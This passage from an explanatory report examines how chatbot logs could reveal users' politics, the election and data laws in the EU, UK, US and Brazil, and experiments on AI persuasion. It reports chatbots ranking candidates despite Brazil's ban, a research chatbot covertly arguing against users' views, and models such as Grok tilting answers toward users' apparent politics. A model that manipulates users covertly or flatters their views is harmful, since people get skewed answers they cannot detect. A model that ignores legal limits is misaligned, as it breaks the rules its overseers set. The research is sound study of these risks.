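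The EU tried to set conditions for lawful political targeting, and two of the largest sellers responded by ending political advertising there. OpenAI's policy also bans political ads, so our Irish party currently cannot advertise on ChatGPT, even if its plan would pass the tests. A company can reverse such a policy much faster than the EU can change a regulation.

Krzysztof Izdebski of the Batory Foundation, a Polish civic organisation, told Pulse-Z that the withdrawal hurts small parties and grassroots groups most, because they have little money and less access to the mainstream media. Researchers have also lost data on what campaigns promote. Izdebski expects parties to try harder to get supporters to spread their messages unpaid, which is harder to monitor.

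Pulse-Z also reports a warning that companies outside the EU could buy data from mobile games or shopping apps and resell it to political actors. A broker could do the same with chatbot logs. Using this data for online political advertisements would already be unlawful, because the political actors wouldn't have collected it from the people themselves. But nobody would find out if they used it for messages in a private Telegram group, which leave no public record, unlike advertisements on large platforms.

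### The UK's exception for parties

The UK has no equivalent of the four tests. The Elections Act 2022 requires much online campaign material to show who is behind it, but it does not require campaigners to stop using personal data to choose their audience.

The Data Protection Act 2018 gives registered parties an exception to Article 9. They may process data revealing people's political opinions without consent if they need to for political activities such as campaigning, fundraising, surveys and casework. If a canvasser hears Denise complain about the asylum centre on her doorstep, the party can record that next to her name. The exception doesn't apply if the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and Denise can tell the party in writing to stop.

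The exception covers only political opinions, so a party that obtained her union agenda would need another ground for recording who belonged to the union. But a party could launch its own chatbot, invite voters to talk about what worries them, and keep the political parts of the logs. It would still have to tell people what it was doing and meet the GDPR's general rules, but it wouldn't necessarily need their explicit consent.

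Companies that supply parties with data face a greater risk of penalties. The ICO's fines after the Cambridge Analytica scandal included £140,000 for Emma's Diary, which advises new and expectant mothers. It had sold data about more than a million people for the Labour Party to use in the 2017 election campaign. A chatbot provider that did this would be in much the same position, since its users also give personal details in return for advice. The ICO later audited the main parties, credit reference agencies and large data brokers, and recommended significant changes.

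Parliament has since considered giving parties more freedom. A data protection bill would have made "democratic engagement" an automatically legitimate reason for using ordinary personal data, including data about people as young as 14, but it had not passed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took over much of that bill but dropped this part and kept the exception for parties.

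### American voter files

American campaigns start from the voter file, a list of registered voters that usually shows which elections each person voted in. Companies obtain these lists from the states, add commercial data and sell the result to campaigns. Where a state doesn't record voters' parties, the companies estimate them. They routinely sell these estimates, which would be special category data in Europe. The ICO found that by September 2015 Cambridge Analytica held voter files from two such companies, L2 and DataTrust, with about 50 data points on each of 160 million people. It also had consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup, with about 500 data points each.

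A score based on chats would be another column in the voter file. Campaigns already have a good idea of how most people vote, so they would probably pay more for information about voters' interest in particular issues, such as which registered Democrats have asked a chatbot at length about border crossings.

Several things might stop them from buying it, but none is dependable:

- **The provider's promises.** If OpenAI sold conversations to a campaign after promising not to share them with advertisers, the FTC could treat that as deception. This works less well against a company that discloses what it collects, as the publisher of Urban VPN Proxy did.
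- **The Stored Communications Act.** If it covers chatbots, which the judge in the Tumbler Ridge case was not persuaded of, a provider generally couldn't disclose what users wrote without consent. A campaign could argue that a score for "worried about immigration" isn't the content of anyone's message.
- **State privacy laws.** They generally let people opt out of the sale of their data, but users have to know about the sale and act.

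A ban on selling logs to anyone, as in the model bill by Winters and colleagues, would probably be easier to defend under *Sorrell v. IMS Health* than a ban on selling them to campaigns, and it would also protect people from employers and insurers. Until a legislature passes such a ban, the main obstacle to selling logs to campaigns is the risk of losing customers. A provider that sold chats to a party would probably lose many users once they heard about it, but a data broker that users have never heard of faces much less of that risk.

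### Brazil's ban on voting advice

Brazil regulates campaigns' handling of personal data and chatbots' answers to voters. Its Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, writes detailed rules for each election cycle.

The rules on data come mostly from the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024). As under Brazil's general privacy law, a campaign needs specific consent to use sensitive data. In election advertising, it also needs specific consent to use any data that could reveal something sensitive, a category broad enough to cover Denise's flood question. The resolution also bans the sale of personal databases, so a campaign couldn't buy scores derived from chats. Candidates may use what they know about people from their own family, church or community group, but need consent to pass it on. In the larger races, the court can demand a risk assessment from any campaign that profiles at least a tenth of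 the electorate using sensitive data or new technology.

Brazil's rules are stricter than the American ones. They are looser than the EU's because advertisers could lawfully use the political views in a person's chats to choose which ads to show them, if that person consented.

On 2 March 2026 the court voted unanimously for new rules on AI in that October's general election (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). Under TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank, recommend or favour candidates or parties, or express opinions about them, even when the user asks. The judge who drafted the rule said it was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. The ban covers the unpaid answers that the EU regulation leaves out, but it doesn't stop providers from storing users' questions.

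Chatbots don't seem to have complied at first. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported in April that they were still answering questions about which candidate was best. The Rio research institute ITS tested seven chatbots in March, before the rules took effect, and again in May. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78% (*Boca de IA*, 2026).

That rise comes entirely from Meta AI, which went from 0% to 100% after Meta replaced its underlying model in April. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from about 77% to 74%. The samples were also small. The May figures appear to rest on 11 answers per chatbot, so one answer could move a chatbot's score by nine points. The researchers also counted any kind of ranking, so a chatbot that declined to name a best candidate but listed the contenders in poll order could be counted as breaching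 the ban. Overall, the ban seems to have made little difference after two months.

The researchers used new accounts and asked each question in a fresh conversation so that earlier chats couldn't affect the answers. This was sensible for measuring compliance, but it means the test can't show whether chatbots recommend different candidates to different people because of what is in their logs. Finding out would require giving several accounts different political histories and then asking the chatbot from each account whom to vote for.

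## What harm can follow from knowing a user's politics?

Rules on political advertising are based on the idea that knowing people's politics gives a campaign power over them. Experiments suggest that this knowledge adds little power to persuade, because a chatbot can already change someone's mind without any information about them. The better-documented danger is that an employer or a government learns someone's politics and punishes them for it.

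### Persuasion without personal data

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against skilled human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a non-political chat. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

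AI also raised more money than canvassers did in a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to AI raised it by about 21p.

The AI models seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

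None of this depends on a conversation log. A campaign could argue with Denise about the asylum centre in the same way without knowing anything about her. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political topic, which ordinary chatbot users seldom do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for a suitable moment to argue. They built their own chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.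 The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

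The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users, and its mentions of basic income were short. It brought up the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the result, because the third of users with the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, and their views moved no further.

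The researchers had told this chatbot each user's opinion, so it already had the political knowledge that privacy campaigners worry about. It used the opinion only to decide which side to argue, so the study doesn't show what a chatbot might achieve by using a long log more cleverly. A company could also train a model specifically to persuade, or make it push harder. But pushing harder may put users off, since even with this restrained version they were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

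Denise would be easier to reach than most users because she brought up the asylum centre herself, whereas immigration came up in only 0.3% of conversations on the researchers' platform. But Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

### What knowing the person adds

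The most widely cited result on whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them. That figure combines the effect of debating an AI with the effect of the AI having personal data. To isolate the effect of the data, an experiment has to compare the same AI with and without them.

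The odds were 48.7% higher when GPT-4 had the details than when it did not. The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that to a calculation error. The corrected range runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. The experiment had only 150 debates in each condition, too few to rule out either a large benefit from personal data or none at all.

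A much larger study found a small benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, ran experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. They tried three kinds of personalisation:

- They gave the model the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as ideology and party.
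- They used all of this information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a likely range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

The two studies' results may be consistent. They measured persuasion differently, so 48.7% and 0.43 points aren't directly comparable, and the smaller study's range includes a small effect. Its design may also have made personal data more useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't persuade people by listing many facts, and choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more.

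Smaller experiments have produced mixed results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its general ones, although the same researchers later stressed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that better models or methods might do more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from tailoring. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence. Its outcomes included how persuasive people considered a message, which is probably easier to change than an opinion about a policy.

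Wrong guesses about a user's politics can backfire. In the donation experiments of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals, while correctly personalised ones beat generic ones in only one of two studies. A campaign that read Denise's letter and addressed her as an opponent of immigration could put her off if her only objection is that the site floods.

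Nobody seems to have tested political persuasion with months of someone's real chat history. The closest experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), was about relationship advice. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot on five consecutive days, and gave some of the chatbots summaries of the earlier sessions. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it had the summaries. A chatbot that someone has used for years may well be more persuasive, but that might be due more to habit than to stored data.

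Political data may be more useful for deciding whom to talk to than for tailoring the message. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy, and 48% of initial opponents supported it after talking to AI. A campaign that knew who disagreed could focus on them. The personalisation experiments don't measure this advantage, because they gave different messages to similar people. In the United States, though, campaigns can already get much of this advantage from voter files.

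### Different answers for different users

A chatbot can also treat users differently without anyone intending to persuade them. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT the views of two invented Americans, a typical Republican and a typical Democrat, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They stored the views either as memories or as custom instructions, a text box where users describe themselves. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored political views.

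When users asked ChatGPT for three ways to improve America, it told the one with Republican instructions that the country should finish barriers on the border. It told the one with Democratic instructions that the country should invest in clean energy and make voter registration automatic. Memory had a milder effect. The Republican's answer recommended teaching national history and supporting local businesses, while the Democrat's recommended diversity programmes. Stored views made little difference to answers about recent news, scientific discoveries or the effects of climate change.

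This was a very small test. The researchers used three accounts and asked most questions only once in each condition, although ChatGPT words its answers differently every time. They also measured the share of distinct words that two answers had in common. The Republican's and Democrat's memory-based answers scored 0.24 on average, while the Republican's memory-based and instruction-based answers scored 0.23. By this measure, two answers for the same politics were no more alike than answers for opposite politics. The difference on border barriers is hard to dismiss as chance, but many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

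Getting ChatGPT to save the views was harder than the researchers expected. They repeated bare political statements up to ten times, and ChatGPT stored none of them. It began saving the views only after longer discussions, and in two cases only after the researchers explicitly told it to remember.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* provides stronger evidence, from 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six companies. In each conversation about abortion, the user revealed a view before asking whether abortion should be legal. On a scale from 0 (never legal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma never took a position. Grok's answers moved towards conservative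 users' views but were centrist for liberal users.

The models were much steadier on questions with settled answers. All six condemned Nazism whatever the user had said. On climate change, only Grok substantially softened its answers for sceptics. Grok was also the only model whose gun control answers followed the view a user had revealed about abortion.

The scripted users revealed their politics in the same chat, so deleting old logs wouldn't have changed the answers. Memory could spread the problem to chats where the user says nothing political, as it did in the ChatGPT test. If Denise later asked whether asylum centres affect local crime, a note about her campaign might tilt the answer towards what she seemed to believe. She couldn't tell that this had happened, because she wouldn't see what ChatGPT told her neighbour.

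These studies measured what chatbots wrote, not whether users' opinions changed afterwards, so whether this does lasting damage is unknown. Some tailoring is harmless or even useful. The clearest harm would be a less accurate answer, such as Grok's to climate sceptics.

### Exposure to employers and governments

People have lost work and liberty because of political records, and those records were often much cruder than a chatbot log. In 2009 the ICO seized the files of the Consulting Association, a British company that had kept a card index on 3,213 construction workers. More than 40 building firms had paid to check names against it. Many of the cards recorded union activity, so a document like Denise's agenda could once have lost a builder a job.

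Technology company employees can also pass on users' political information. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had looked up the private account details of people who criticised the Saudi government. An employee with access to chat logs could learn far more about a user than an email address and phone number.

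Chat logs have already reached readers their users never expected. Search engines listed shared conversations, a browser extension copied private ones for a data broker, FBI agents seized Bradley Heppner's documents, and publishers obtained millions of logs for a copyright case. None of these cases depended on a political opinion inferred from a log. That is only mildly reassuring, because an employer who rejects someone over their politics has no reason to say so. The Consulting Association operated for 16 years before the ICO found its files.

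Many users don't know about these risks. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), only 25% of respondents knew that the government can subpoena AI chats, and about a third of AI users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. CyberInsider reports that the survey covered 1,944 US adults from an online panel. DuckDuckGo benefits from these results because it sells itself as a more private alternative to other chatbots. However, the results fit other research that found few people read privacy policies.

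The danger depends heavily on where the user lives. In England, a worker whose employer punished them for union membership would have legal remedies, but would first have to find out that this was the reason. In an authoritarian country, someone who asks a chatbot about opposition parties could go to prison, and a court there might not care whether their politics had been inferred correctly.

### Self-censorship

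Logs could also do harm even if nobody reads them, if people stop asking questions because they fear someone might. The best-known evidence is Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism", before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The articles had more than 81 million views over the 32 months studied.

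Citizen Lab (2016), the research group where Penney was a fellow, reported that traffic to these articles dropped by nearly 30%. It fell further for the topics that a separate group of internet users had rated as especially private. This supports Penney's explanation, since a general loss of interest in terrorism wouldn't obviously reduce traffic most for the more private topics.

The study is still indirect evidence about chatbots. It counted page views, so it can't show who stopped reading or why. Its subject was terrorism, which people may have expected the government to monitor, and someone who avoids reading about bombs might still ask a chatbot which party would cut their taxes. The revelations were also front-page news for months, while a notice in a chatbot's settings gets much less attention.

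Research shows that chatbot users are generally cautious. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 American users and found them reluctant to type in card numbers and social security numbers but more relaxed about sharing their tastes and relationships. The researchers recruited partly through social media and friends, so the sample doesn't represent all users. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), several people said they had become more careful after using a panel designed to help them spot private information in their messages. One described removing or faking personal details before sending a prompt.

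Removing a name is sensible and does the user little harm, but giving up on a political question is the harm that Richards's theory of intellectual privacy predicts. No published study seems to have measured how often chatbot users give up on such questions. A provider could find out by clearly reminding a random group of users how long it keeps chats and who may read them, then comparing how many political questions they ask with how many other users ask. Users may be censoring themselves less because they know little about these practices. If so, better privacy notices could increase self-censorship unless the protections improved too.

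### How strong is the evidence for each harm?

The table starts with the harm that has the strongest evidence. Extra persuasion comes last even though researchers have studied it most, because the largest study found only a small effect.

| Harm | Evidence | Approach it supports most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishment by employers or governments | Strong for other political records; chat logs do leak, but the known leaks above didn't turn on inferred politics | Confidentiality |
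| Answers that follow the user's politics | Good evidence that answers change; little on lasting damage | Restricting uses |
| Self-censorship | One strong study of Wikipedia; almost nothing on politics and chatbots | Confidentiality |
| Extra persuasion from personal data | Good evidence of a small effect | Restricting uses, but only weakly |

Confidentiality most directly addresses exposure to employers, but it doesn't address theft or court orders. Keeping logs for less time would reduce those risks, and doesn't require classing the logs as political data.

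Self-censorship is also a reason to protect the whole log, because people decide what to type before any software classifies it. If the law protected only political chats, Denise would have to guess whether her question about flooding counted as political. This argument supports both campaigners who would class whole logs as political data and supporters of confidentiality, but neither group can yet show that many people are censoring themselves.

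Restricting how providers use data is the best remedy for chatbots that change their answers based on a user's politics. Lawmakers could bar a provider from using stored political views to shape later answers unless the user asks for it, and auditors could use paired test accounts to check compliance. The rule wouldn't stop a chatbot from agreeing with what someone had just typed, because that problem comes from how companies train their models.

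A rule about personal data would miss most of the danger of political persuasion, because a company that secretly instructed its chatbot to argue for a party could influence users without trying to guess their politics. A ban on undisclosed political persuasion would address that directly, and outsiders could look for violations in the chatbot's answers without reading anyone's logs.
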